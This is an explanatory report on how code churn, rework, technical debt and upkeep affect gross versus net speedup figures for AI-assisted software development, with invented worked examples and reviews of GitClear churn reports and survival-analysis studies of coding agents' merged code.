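# Code churn, rework and technical debt in measures of AI-assisted output

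## What churn, rework and technical debt mean for a speedup figure

AI systems can draft computer code much faster than people can, and researchers usually express the benefit as a speedup, meaning how many times longer the same work takes without AI. But code requires more work after the first draft. Colleagues review it, developers repair or discard parts of it, and later changes have to fit around what remains. Software engineers discuss this later work in terms of code churn, rework and technical debt. A speedup figure that leaves it out can differ a good deal from one that counts it.

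An invented example shows where the extra work comes from. An online shop that charges only in euros wants to accept US dollars. A developer gives the job to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with limited human direction. The agent's first attempt alters the wrong checkout page, and the developer discards it after an hour. The second attempt works. It takes four hours of the developer's time, mostly writing instructions and testing the result, and adds 400 lines to the shop's code.

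The agent then opens a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for review. A colleague reads it and asks for clearer names and the removal of a duplicated exchange-rate lookup. The agent makes the revisions and the colleague checks them, which takes the two people three hours in total. The colleague then accepts the pull request and merges it, adding the new lines to the project.

A week later a customer complains that a dollar refund came out one cent short. The code rounds the amount twice. The developer needs two hours to find the mistake and rewrites 30 of the 400 lines. Those two hours are rework, which is effort spent correcting or redoing submitted or merged work rather than extending it. The revisions during review were also rework. Code churn is the share of newly written lines that somebody changes or deletes within a stated time, often two weeks. Churn on the dollar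 change is therefore 30 of 400 lines, or 7.5%.

Six months later, the shop wants to accept Japanese yen. The agent had handled dollars by writing a special case into each of eleven files, where one table of currencies would have served them all. That code treats every currency as having cents, which the yen doesn't have. Adding the yen therefore takes fourteen hours instead of the eight it would have taken with a table. The special cases are technical debt, meaning shortcomings in code that make later changes take more work. The six extra hours are interest, the extra time spent working around the debt. The principal is the time needed to remove the debt, here perhaps ten hours to build the table and clear out the special cases. Until someone does that, each new currency is likely to incur some interest.

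Upkeep is the broader term for all later work needed to keep code usable, whether people or agents do it. The upkeep of the dollar change includes the refund fix, the six extra hours spent on the yen, and routine jobs such as adapting the code when the payment company changes its systems.

Avgeriou (2017) credits the debt metaphor to the programmer Ward Cunningham. *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025), a manifesto from a workshop on the subject, defines debt more formally as design or implementation choices "that are expedient in the short term" but can make future changes more costly or impossible. Its definition of interest covers slower work, loss of quality and the defects that the debt induces. If the special cases cause a bug in the yen code, the hours spent repairing it are both rework and interest, so a total should include them only once.

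### Gross and net speedup

Gross speedup is the time needed to produce a first version without AI divided by the time needed with AI, ignoring later work. If the developer would have needed twelve hours to write the dollar feature by hand, instead of the four it took with AI, the gross speedup is 3. Net speedup is the same ratio after adding the time for review, discarded attempts, rework and later upkeep to both times.

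With the agent, the discarded attempt adds one hour, review three, the refund two and the yen six, which brings the total to sixteen hours. The total by hand is uncertain because nobody wrote that version of the code. Perhaps the developer would have built the table of currencies from the start and spent only three further hours on review and repair. The total by hand is then fifteen hours, and the agent made the work slightly slower. Or perhaps the developer, in the same hurry, would have scattered the same special cases over the same eleven files. The six hours of interest then count toward the total by hand as well, which rises to twenty-one, and the net speedup is about 1.3. Counting later work only for the AI-written version would give a wrong answer in either case.

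A net speedup lower than the gross one is not, by itself, evidence that AI writes worse code, because adding equal further work to both versions lowers the ratio. Suppose the agent's version takes 4 hours and the developer's takes 12, the code is equally good, and each version needs 9 more hours of work. The agent still saves 8 hours, but the speedup falls from 3 (12/4) to about 1.6 (21/13).

The net speedup exceeds the gross speedup only if AI reduces the later work by a larger factor than it reduces the work of the first draft. This could happen if an agent writes tests that a hurried developer would have skipped, or if agents do most of the maintenance with little human time. AI-written code also doesn't necessarily need more maintenance. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that none of five coding agents imposed a measurably higher maintenance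 burden per line than human contributors to the same projects. However, an agent that writes twice as many lines for the same feature would double the total burden even if the burden per line were equal.

Most published speedups are gross. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how easily developers can build on code written with AI assistance, lists three from earlier work: 55.8% for writing a small web server in JavaScript, 21% for C++ tasks at Google and 42.3% for algorithmic tasks in Python at ANZ Bank. Such experiments measure how quickly people complete a task, and whatever happens to the code afterwards lies outside them. (Percentages need some care as well. If 55.8% means a reduction in time, the ratio is about 2.3; if it means an increase in speed, the ratio is about 1.6.)

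Studies of everyday work tend to measure output only up to the merge. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, notes that field studies of AI coding assistants use completed or merged pull requests as their main measure of productivity, and relies on merges too. Merges are practical to measure because they have a date, happen early and, on public projects, are visible to anyone. The yen extension came half a year after the dollar change, other people may have done it, and no record links its extra hours to that earlier change. Researchers who wait for such extra work to appear may also end up describing an AI model that developers no longer use.

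Hua writes that a merge "only shows that the developer considered the work done". In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The review step in the shop example therefore often does not take place. Hua could look for reverts, in which somebody undoes a merged change, but could not see ordinary repairs like the one to the refund code. Other research has the same gap. Xia and Miller (2026) observe in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* that almost all knowledge about the quality of agents' code comes from measurements at or before the merge.

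### Lines, hours and future costs

Churn describes changes to lines of code, so a program can compute it from a project's history, which records every change and its date. Rework is effort, and the history does not record the hours people spend. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) use "rework" for the effort needed to bring code up to a project's standards, and they ask who does it. This matters because a speedup measured only on the author leaves out reviewers' hours. Technical debt is the extra work that code will require later, so people can only estimate it at the time of the merge.

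The refund fix was both churn and rework, and the two often occur together. But churn, rework and technical debt can each occur alone, so one can't reliably stand in for another.

A planned refactor, in which developers restructure code without changing what it does, can produce churn without rework. Suppose a team merges a temporary layer while replacing its payment code, so the old and new versions can run side by side. Ten days later, the team deletes the layer as planned. Every line of the layer counts as churn, though nobody has corrected anything.

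Rework without churn happens when the fault is old. Suppose a developer spends three days tracing a wrong tax total to one line that a colleague wrote four years ago. The history shows only one changed line, and that line was far too old for the fix to count as churn. If the code around it is sound, there is no debt either.

A bad design in working code that nobody has reason to change is debt without churn, and it looks excellent by any count of changed lines. Avgeriou and colleagues call debt an "actual or contingent liability", and in their account interest stops accumulating when somebody resolves the debt or when circumstances change so that it no longer matters, for instance because developers no longer touch the code. If a team retires a badly designed module without ever having changed it, the bad design will have caused no extra work. Subtracting the full principal of every flaw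 from a speedup would therefore overstate the correction. Avgeriou and colleagues add that automated tools flag some violations that are not debt, for example because they incur no interest.

Software vendors do not distinguish between these terms. Hatica's *Code Churn LoC*, the documentation for a commercial tool that tracks developers' work, defines "code churn or rework" as any code deleted or rewritten within 21 days of merging. It files later modifications under "refactor" and describes them as usually acceptable. Under that rule, the team's planned deletion of its temporary layer counts as rework. The refund fix counts against the dollar change, as it should, but any special cases that the developers modified for the yen go under "refactor", even though the debt there took three times as many hours as the refund.

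Older uses of "churn" are broader still. Microsoft's *Code Churn Excel Report* counts all lines that a team added, deleted or modified over the most recent four weeks, so a team that spent the month writing only new features would have high churn. O'Reilly's *Code Churn*, a chapter in a book on software engineering research, describes how researchers used this broad measure, taking the amount of change between Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack to help predict where defects would cluster. The measure is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't distinguish rewritten code from new code, so readers need to check which definition a churn figure uses.

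Sorting later changes by purpose clears up part of the confusion. Xia and Miller class bug fixes, security fixes and reverts as corrective; updates to the outside software a project depends on as adaptive; new features, performance work and documentation as perfective; refactoring, tests and formatting as preventive; and releases and similar changes as administrative. This scheme correctly labels the refund fix corrective and the planned refactor preventive. But it labels the yen extension perfective, because it adds a feature, and doesn't separate out the six hours of interest. Such labels can identify repairs, but to show that a new feature took longer than it should have, someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken in better code.

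### Why the distinction matters for AI research

Companies that develop AI now publish figures on how much it speeds up their own work, and others use those figures to judge the pace of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports how much code each engineer contributes and says that this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain; OpenAI publishes comparable data. News organisations cite such figures as evidence that AI development is accelerating, as in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers may need this kind of data to fit regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation, and *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation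 that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models. But METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, cautions that code output is difficult to map to productivity in research and development. A count of merged lines includes lines that developers will delete within two weeks and omits the hours they will spend repairing the rest. It also omits any maintenance that AI saves them, so a regulator who treats the count as a net speedup could overestimate or underestimate the gain.

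## Working out a net speedup, step by step

A net speedup compares the cost of one kept change without AI and with it. A kept change is one that the team merges and does not revert. For each side of the comparison,

cost per kept change = (writing + review) ÷ share of attempts kept + rework + upkeep

and the net speedup is the cost without AI divided by the cost with AI. Dividing by the share kept spreads the hours spent on discarded attempts over the attempts that succeed. Rework and upkeep stay outside the division because only kept changes need them.

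The figures in this example are invented. Without AI, a typical change takes a team 8 hours to write and 1 hour to review, and the team keeps 90% of its attempts. Each kept change then needs 2 hours of rework and 5 hours of upkeep. With AI, writing takes 3 hours, review 2, rework 3 and upkeep 6, and the team keeps 80% of its attempts. Rework means corrections in the first month after the merge, and upkeep means all other work on the change until the end of its first year. Revisions during review count as review rather than rework, because the team may still discard the change after revising it.

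| Costs counted so far | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 8 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Writing and review | 9 | 5 | 1.80 |
| The same, divided by the share kept | 10 | 6.25 | 1.60 |
| Plus rework | 12 | 9.25 | 1.30 |
| Plus upkeep for one year | 17 | 15.25 | 1.11 |

AI saves this team 5 hours on the first draft of a change but only 1.75 hours per kept change over the year.

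Counting upkeep can also raise the net speedup. If the AI version needed 2.5 hours of upkeep instead of 6, its total would be 11.75 hours and the net speedup would be 1.45, up from 1.30 before upkeep. Any AI upkeep below about 3.9 hours (5 divided by 1.30) would also raise the speedup.

### Which hours belong in each step

Writing time includes prompting the AI, waiting for its output, checking that output and writing code by hand, all of which METR (2026) lists in a note on how to turn its measurements of AI ability into a research speedup. The total should also include review time, no matter who does the reviewing. Xu and colleagues found that after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, experienced core developers on open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less original code.

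*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division to compare AI models on price, dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. At 80%, a success takes 1.25 attempts on average, so 5 hours per attempt become 6.25 hours per kept change. This assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If an agent fails because the task is too hard for it, another try will probably fail too, and the developer may write the change by hand instead. In the example, that would mean 5 hours for the agent's attempt plus 10 hours of manual work in one case out of five, or 7 hours on average. The speedup at this stage would then be 1.43 rather than 1.60.

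A team that records its hours can avoid the assumption. *SkillJuror* (2026), a study of how the organisation of instructions affects agents' behaviour, adds up the minutes of all attempts and divides by the number that passed. This method also counts an attempt that a developer abandons after ten minutes as ten minutes, rather than as a complete attempt.

People also discard some of their own attempts. Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert is almost always right, a reasonable simplification for their test questions. In the software example, assuming that the team keeps every manual attempt would lower the speedup at this stage from 1.60 to 1.44.

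METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code and corrected for discarded work in the numerator of the speedup ratio. An AI model estimated from each transcript how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output, counting nothing for failed or abandoned work. METR divided that estimate by the time the staff had spent, including time on the failures. The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 per person. METR regards them as soft upper bounds on the true gain, partly because the model assessed each session separately and so could count work that a later session undid.

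### Human hours, elapsed time or total cost

The example counts human hours, which makes sense if the team is short of people's time. But it is hard to assign hours to tasks once a developer runs several agents at once. In a trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025, some developers had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. The transcript analysis dealt with this by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each active window once, however many sessions the person had open.

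Elapsed time matters more when other work has to wait for the result. For example, a researcher may not be able to design the next experiment until the current one finishes. Human hours and elapsed time can also move in opposite directions. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that review times increased after companies adopted coding agents. If a change takes five fewer hours to write but waits two more days for a reviewer, the team saves effort but gets the change later.

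Neither measure includes the cost of computing. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes adding up the costs of the model, the context it reads, tools, isolated test environments, automated builds, review, security checks, rework and production failures. A cheap model can raise this total if it needs more retries or leaves reviewers more to correct. *ACEM* (2026), another cost model for work by agents, criticises earlier productivity studies for leaving out the running costs of AI tools.

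The omission is no longer small at AI companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher there used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) describes how quickly this spending has grown. By November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the highest bills at $23,000 a day.

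Suppose an hour of work in the invented example costs $100. A kept change then costs $1,700 without AI and $1,525 with it, excluding computing costs. AI is cheaper if the agent's computing costs less than $175 per kept change. At $300, the ratio of total costs is 0.93, although the ratio of human hours is still 1.11.

METR prefers money to time for comparing people with agents, because a laboratory decides how to divide a budget between them. It tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and a count of human hours would have missed nearly all of that. METR also thought only about 70% of the best models' contributions were good enough to merge, so each mergeable contribution cost about 1.4 times as much as the average one. A drawback of using money is that the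 answer depends on wages and on computing prices that change quickly. Someone who wants to know whether a team of fixed size can do more work may still prefer human hours.

### How far ahead to count, and at what price

The choice of a one-year horizon affects the example's result. The main reason to look further ahead is that most of the work on software comes after the first version. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human-written and AI-generated code, says maintenance and further development account for most of the lifetime cost. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 90%.

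If upkeep continues at 5 hours a year for the manual version and 6 for the AI version, the two totals become equal after two years and nine months. After five years, the net speedup is 0.94. If the AI version needs only 2.5 hours a year, the five-year figure is 1.70. Over longer periods, the speedup approaches the ratio of the upkeep hours alone, and the time spent writing the first draft matters less.

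With a short horizon, the team can measure the hours instead of forecasting them. A short horizon also suits code with a short life. A script for a single experiment may need no upkeep after a month, while a payment system may run for ten years, so it makes sense to base the horizon on how long the team expects to use the code.

Over a long horizon, the team also has to decide whether an hour of work in five years counts as much as an hour today. One reason to discount later hours is that time saved now can go into work that brings benefits sooner. A company racing to release a product may value early hours very highly. One reason not to discount them is that they are just as long for the people who work them, who may not be the ones who gained from the fast first draft.

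An ordinary discount rate changes little. At 5% a year, the one-year result stays at about 1.1 and the five-year result rises only from 0.94 to 0.95. At 30% a year, the five-year result is 1.00, because the later hours of work, on which the AI version does worse, count for much less. If the team might delete the code before it needs that work, it is clearer to estimate the chance directly and reduce the expected upkeep of both versions accordingly than to use a high discount rate, as some people do.

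Future agents may also do the upkeep more cheaply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But upkeep may require the newest models, not just last year's performance at a lower price. Ord points out that the cost of running the most capable agents could grow faster than the length of the tasks they can do, which would make them less competitive with people over time. Cheaper computing also reduces human hours only if people hand over more of the work, and it is unclear how much of the upkeep still needs a person.

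Even if upkeep takes less time in the future, the saving may apply to both versions, since an agent can maintain code that a person wrote. Suppose future agents halve the human hours of upkeep. If they do so for both versions, the totals are 14.5 and 12.25 hours and the net speedup is 1.18. If they do so only for the AI version, the net speedup is 1.39. The higher figure is correct for a comparison with a world that has no AI at all, but wrong for a team deciding whether to use AI for today's change, because that team will have agents next year either way.

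### Charging one side only, and charging twice

A common mistake is to charge AI for all of its churn as though manual code had none. Suppose that developers change or delete 10% of the AI-written lines within two weeks. An analyst might multiply the gross speedup of 2.67 by 0.90 and report 2.40. But if 7% of manual lines churn over the same period, the like-for-like correction is 0.90 divided by 0.93, and the result is 2.58. (These churn rates are invented too.)

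The same mistake causes a larger error when the comparison is in hours. In the example, adding rework only to the AI side gives a speedup of 1.08 instead of the correct 1.30. Also adding upkeep only to the AI side gives 0.66 instead of 1.11, which makes a modest gain look like a large loss.

Another mistake is to count rework twice, by subtracting churned lines from output and also adding the hours of rework to the time spent. If a developer replaces 40 lines of a 400-line change with 40 new ones, the team still has a complete change, and the hours of rewriting fully account for the fault. An analyst who adds those hours and also cuts the AI version's output by 10% would lower the net speedup from 1.11 to 1.00 and conclude that AI had saved no time.

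It is right to subtract lines from output when developers delete them without replacing them, because the team then has less than it spent time producing. If a team reverts a merged change, it can lower the share of attempts kept or record the lost hours as rework, but it should not do both, because that would count the same loss twice.

### What economists do about quality and wear

Economists who measure growth have similar problems. Products change in quality from year to year, so statisticians adjust prices to account for this. Part of what a country produces only replaces things that have worn out, and they subtract that part as depreciation.

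The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* gives an example of quality adjustment. A product's price rises 60%, from $1.25 to $2.00, but $0.50 of the new price reflects improvements to the product. Without them the price would be $1.50, so the quality-adjusted increase is only 20%. For computers, statisticians can estimate the adjustment from how prices vary with features such as speed and memory, a method called hedonic pricing. Strassner and Wasshausen (2021), in *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*, explain that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis wants its price indexes to capture such improvements accurately.

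With code, the adjustment often has to go the other way, because AI can use more lines for the same function. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, adjusts this figure using an earlier METR trial, in which ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4. The range is wide and comes from older models, so the correction is uncertain. Kwa also doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because output per person more than tripled after AI was already writing most of the code.

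Chen and Stratton came closer to a hedonic adjustment. In their data from about 700 companies, lines of code rose by 30% after the companies adopted agents, but they could rule out a rise of more than 12% in the number of completed work items. The items might have become larger, which would hide a gain, so they trained a model to predict how long each item would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change, which makes it less likely that a simple count of items understated what the companies produced.

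The measured speedup also depends on which tasks are counted, a problem that METR (2026) connects to the theory of price indexes. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer writes eight of them in the same four hours. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. The new day's work would once have taken twelve hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.5. If the engineer divides the day sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two. The gap between the two speedups widens as AI gets faster. If pull requests became five times as fast, the speedup would be 1.67 for the old tasks and 3 for the new ones. A net speedup per kept change therefore needs to compare the same mix of changes with and without AI. Otherwise, the time saved will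 include all the hours of manual work for tools that nobody would have built by hand.

Adjusting for quality makes sense when the AI and manual versions differ in what the team receives at merge. If the AI version in the example came with documentation that users value and that would take an hour to write by hand, a fair comparison would add that hour to the manual side, giving a net speedup of 1.18. Tests are harder to adjust for because much of their value is in making later repairs quicker, and the upkeep hours already include that saving.

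Depreciation is a good model for costs that arise later. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts everything a country produces, including machines that replace worn-out ones, while net domestic product subtracts depreciation. *Why Net Domestic Product Should Replace Gross Domestic Product* (2003) argues that the gap between the two widened as companies invested more in computers and other short-lived equipment, so GDP growth increasingly overstated growth in what was left to consume or invest after replacing worn-out equipment.

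AI could have the same effect on software if it leads teams to write code that they soon replace. Suppose a company ships 100 features a year without AI, 10 of which replace features that no longer work. With AI it ships 200, and 60 are replacements. Gross output has doubled, but net output has grown from 90 to 140, a factor of 1.56. The gross figure of 200 includes the replacements, so subtracting them does not count them twice.

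Depreciation also covers the debt still in the code when the horizon ends, which the worked example leaves out. If the team expects to spend two more hours cleaning up the AI version after the first year, and none on the manual one, the net speedup falls from 1.11 to 0.99. The team should add those hours only if it expects to spend them.

A team can read the time to a first draft from its records, but to work out a net speedup it has to estimate future work on its code. National statisticians face a similar problem. They regard income as a net concept but still mostly publish gross figures. According to United Nations guidance, a practical reason is that the depreciation in company accounts generally does not meet their requirements, so they have to estimate the present value of a country's whole stock of fixed assets.

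## Measuring how soon new code is rewritten

Churn is the easiest of the later problems to measure, and the best-known figures come from GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing code and developers' output. In its reports, GitClear advises managers to watch the same measures that its product tracks, and much of its data comes from customers' private code, which outsiders can't check. But a report from January 2026 was much more favourable to AI than the earlier ones.

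### GitClear's definitions and figures

*Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) classifies 153 million lines of code that developers changed between January 2020 and December 2023, in commercial projects and in open-source ones such as React. It counts a line as churned if a developer pushed it to the project's shared repository and then reverted or substantially revised it within two weeks.

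Harding and Kloster count a line as moved if a developer cuts it from one place and pastes it unchanged into another file or function, which people often do when they reorganise code for reuse. They count a line as copy/pasted if it appears in identical form in several files or functions within a single commit (one recorded set of changes). Copying a function a colleague wrote last year therefore doesn't count, and they suspect the true amount of copying could be double what they measured.

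| Share of changed lines | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churned | 3.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Moved | 25.0% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| Copy/pasted | 8.3% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% |

In these years, AI assistance mostly meant GitHub Copilot suggesting code as a person typed. The report also projects that churn would double between 2021 and 2024, to 7.1%. Harding and Kloster got this figure by having an OpenAI model fit a curve to the existing data and extend it by a year.

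In the same report, 71.3% of the lines that developers updated or deleted in 2023 were less than two weeks old, up from 64.7% in 2022. This is a share of the revised lines only, so it does not mean that developers revise 71% of new code within two weeks. The figure is much larger than the churn rate and easy to mistake for it.

The next report, GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), extended the data to 211 million lines and to the end of 2024. Copy/pasted lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time. According to Bowley's *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*, moved lines fell 44% in one year, to below 10% of changes in 2024.

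Reported increases in duplication vary widely. Maric (2026) gives a rise from 8.3% to 12.3% of changed lines. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* gives 8% in 2021 and 18% in 2025, but the 18% may be a projection, since the report's data ended in 2024 and it included projections for 2025. The report's headline is "4x more code cloning", and an InfoWorld article quoted on GitClear's press page says that duplicated blocks became eight times as frequent in 2024. The share of duplicated lines and the number of duplicated blocks can grow at very different rates, so a reported rise in duplication is hard to interpret without knowing which was measured.

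The latest of these studies, by GitClear and GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, a period that includes the arrival of coding agents. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication, here defined as five or more consecutive repeated lines, rose by 81%, while moved code fell by 70%. Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year fell by 74%. Code that suppresses errors without fixing their cause became 47% more common. GitClear's chief executive, William Harding, said churn rose "only somewhat".

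LeadDev compares some of these changes with pre-AI times, but the data begin in 2023. Harding and Kloster had assumed Copilot's prevalence was already 30% by then.

The first two reports measure moved code as a share of all changed lines, so the share can fall even if developers reorganise as much code as before. Suppose a team changes 4,000 lines a month, and 1,000 of them (25%) are moves. If AI helps the team add another 6,000 lines a month and the team still moves 1,000, the share drops to 10%. The team now reorganises less relative to the amount of code it produces, which may well cause problems later.

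### Nine times the churn

By late 2025, GitClear could measure how much individual developers used Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. In *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, Harding (2026) sorted 2,172 developer-weeks from September to December 2025 by how heavily the developer used these tools. Harding measured output in Diff Delta, GitClear's own metric for durable code change.

| Level of AI use | Output per week | Churned lines per week |
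|---|---|---|
| None | 221 | 9 |
| Regular | 938 | 87 |
| Heaviest (few developers) | 3,084 | 173 |

Relative to their output, regular AI users churned about 2.2 times as much code. The widely repeated figure of about nine times counts churned lines without adjusting for output, which was about 4.2 times as high among regular users. For the heaviest users, the adjusted ratio was only about 1.4, although that group was small. Regular users also had 4.1 times as many copy/pasted lines, roughly in proportion to their output.

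Harding doesn't credit AI with most of the difference in output. Senior engineers and start-ups adopted the tools early, and the median developer at a start-up produces 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large company. People also use AI more in weeks when they are busy building something. When Harding compared regular users' output with their own output in the same week of 2024, it had risen by about 25%.

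The report's summary puts this 25% next to the ninefold churn, but the 25% compares developers with their earlier selves, while the ninefold figure compares them with other developers. The two figures therefore don't show that a 25% gain comes with nine times as much rewriting. Seniority, type of company and type of week can affect churn as well as output. A fair comparison would need the same developers' churn in 2024.

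### Why the trend does not show that AI caused it

GitClear's yearly figures show that churn rose while AI tools spread, but they do not separate lines AI wrote from lines people wrote. Other changes over the same years could also have contributed to the rise. For example, GitClear may have gained customers who rewrite their code more often, or companies may have started more experimental projects.

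Harding and Kloster report a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot's prevalence, which they assumed was 0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. With so few yearly values, almost any two rising quantities will correlate strongly. Over the same three years, the correlation between churn and the calendar year is about 0.95.

Working habits can also change churn without changing the amount of wasted effort. A developer who used to push code once a day may push it every hour when working with an agent. The history then includes intermediate versions that nobody else would have seen before, and each replaced line counts as churn. Harding and Kloster describe churned code as "either incomplete or erroneous" when its author pushed it, but incomplete code does not necessarily indicate a problem.

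A better test would identify whether AI or a person wrote each line, compare the two kinds of code in the same project over the same period, and follow the code for longer than two weeks.

### How survival analysis works

Longer follow-up is difficult for the newest code, which has not existed long enough. If a study ends in December, it can observe a line from January for eleven months but a line from July for only five. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, was designed for this situation.

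For each line of code, the researcher measures the time from when its pull request merges to when a later commit first changes or deletes the line. If the line is still unchanged when the study ends, the researcher knows only that it lasted at least that long, and statisticians call the observation censored.

Suppose that a team merges 100 lines and changes 10 of them in the first month. Another 30 are too recent for the researcher to follow past the first month. Of the remaining 60, the team changes 6 in the second month. The chance of a line staying unchanged is 90% in the first month (90 of 100) and 90% in the second (54 of 60). The chance of it lasting both months is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so an estimated 19% of lines change within two months. Leaving out the 30 recent lines would give 23% (16 of 70), and assuming they never change would give 16% (16 of 100).

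Researchers usually compare two groups with a hazard ratio, which is how likely AI-written lines are to change at any moment compared with human-written lines. If developers change 1 in 1,000 of the surviving human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means they change 0.8 in 1,000 of the surviving AI lines that day. A ratio above 1 means AI-written lines change sooner.

The hazard ratio differs from the ratio of the total shares changed. If developers have changed 30% of the human lines by some date, a constant hazard ratio of 0.8 implies that they have changed about 25% of the AI lines, a share that is 17% lower rather than 20% lower. In practice the ratio is rarely constant, and a single published figure is an average over the whole period.

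### Whether agents' code is disposable

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) used this method to test whether teams merge agents' code quickly and then soon rewrite or delete it. They call this the disposable code hypothesis and derived it from GitClear's churn figures.

The researchers took their data from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests with labels for the agent that contributed to each one. Their sample has 1,470 pull requests from agents and 1,332 from people, all merged in 215 open-source repositories between late December 2024 and the end of July 2025. They followed the code until the end of 2025, so they could observe every line for at least five months. They separated Devin, which developers give whole tasks, from four agents that work under closer supervision: Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

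Some projects rewrite code constantly and others hardly change, so the main analysis compared agents' lines only with human lines in the same repository. It also gave every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues explain why with a hypothetical repository of 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody changes. In this example, 91% of the human lines change, but they all come from 1% of the pull requests.

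The hazard ratio for agents' code was 0.83, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.93, so developers changed agents' lines later than human lines. The interval is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the study has not established a difference. The result came from the supervised agents, whose ratio was 0.76, and in particular from Copilot and Codex. Devin's ratio was 0.95, and its interval included 1.

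The difference took months to appear. The hazard ratio for all agents was 1.01 in the first 14 days and 0.65 after day 90, so a study of two-week churn would have found no overall difference. In the first 14 days, developers changed 9.6% of human lines, 8.3% of lines from supervised agents and 12.0% of lines from Devin.

These rates suggest that the correction for early churn is usually small. Calculated like for like, as in the earlier example, the correction multiplies a gross speedup by 1.01 for the supervised agents and 0.97 for Devin, so a speedup of 2.67 would become 2.71 or 2.60. Churn would have to be far higher than in any of these projects to cancel a large gain in speed, although a few changed lines can take many hours of debugging.

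These results don't establish that agents write more durable code than people. The result depends on the weighting, and when every line counts equally, the hazard ratio for all agents is 0.91, with an interval that includes 1. The merge dates also differ. The median pull request from a supervised agent merged in June, and the median human one in April. Comparing only code from the same repository and month changes the supervised agents' ratio to 0.96, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.24, but few months in any one repository contained both kinds of code.

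The kind of code also affects how soon it is rewritten. About 36% of the supervised agents' lines were in test files, compared with 24% of human lines, and developers tend to leave tests unchanged for longer. Adjusting for the type of file and how often it had changed before removed about a quarter of the difference. Code may last because it works well or because nobody uses that part of the program.

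The evidence against the disposable code hypothesis is stronger than the evidence that agent code is more durable. Rahman and colleagues did not find significantly faster rewriting for agents as a group with any unit or weighting they tried. This result applies only to code that passed review, since the study excludes unmerged pull requests.

### Five agents over 90 days

*Not All Agents Are Equal*, the 90-day study mentioned earlier, also used AIDev. It covers 26,283 merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The agents differed more from one another than they did, as a group, from people.

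| Author | Pull requests with a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the rates for Codex and Devin differed from the human rate by more than chance would readily explain. The study found reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses code that a developer rewrites without calling the change a revert, and it may count reverts of other changes to the same file. At least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex pull requests came from repositories that contributed no human pull requests, so differences between projects may explain part of the gap between Codex and people.

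This study measures churn as the number of later commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines in the original pull request, rather than as a share of lines. Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. But the median Claude Code pull request was 495 lines long, while the median human one was 52. If both files received the same number of later commits, this difference in size alone would make Claude Code's churn look almost ten times lower. The raw number of later commits was only slightly lower for Claude Code, so most of its apparent advantage comes from dividing by the size of the pull request.

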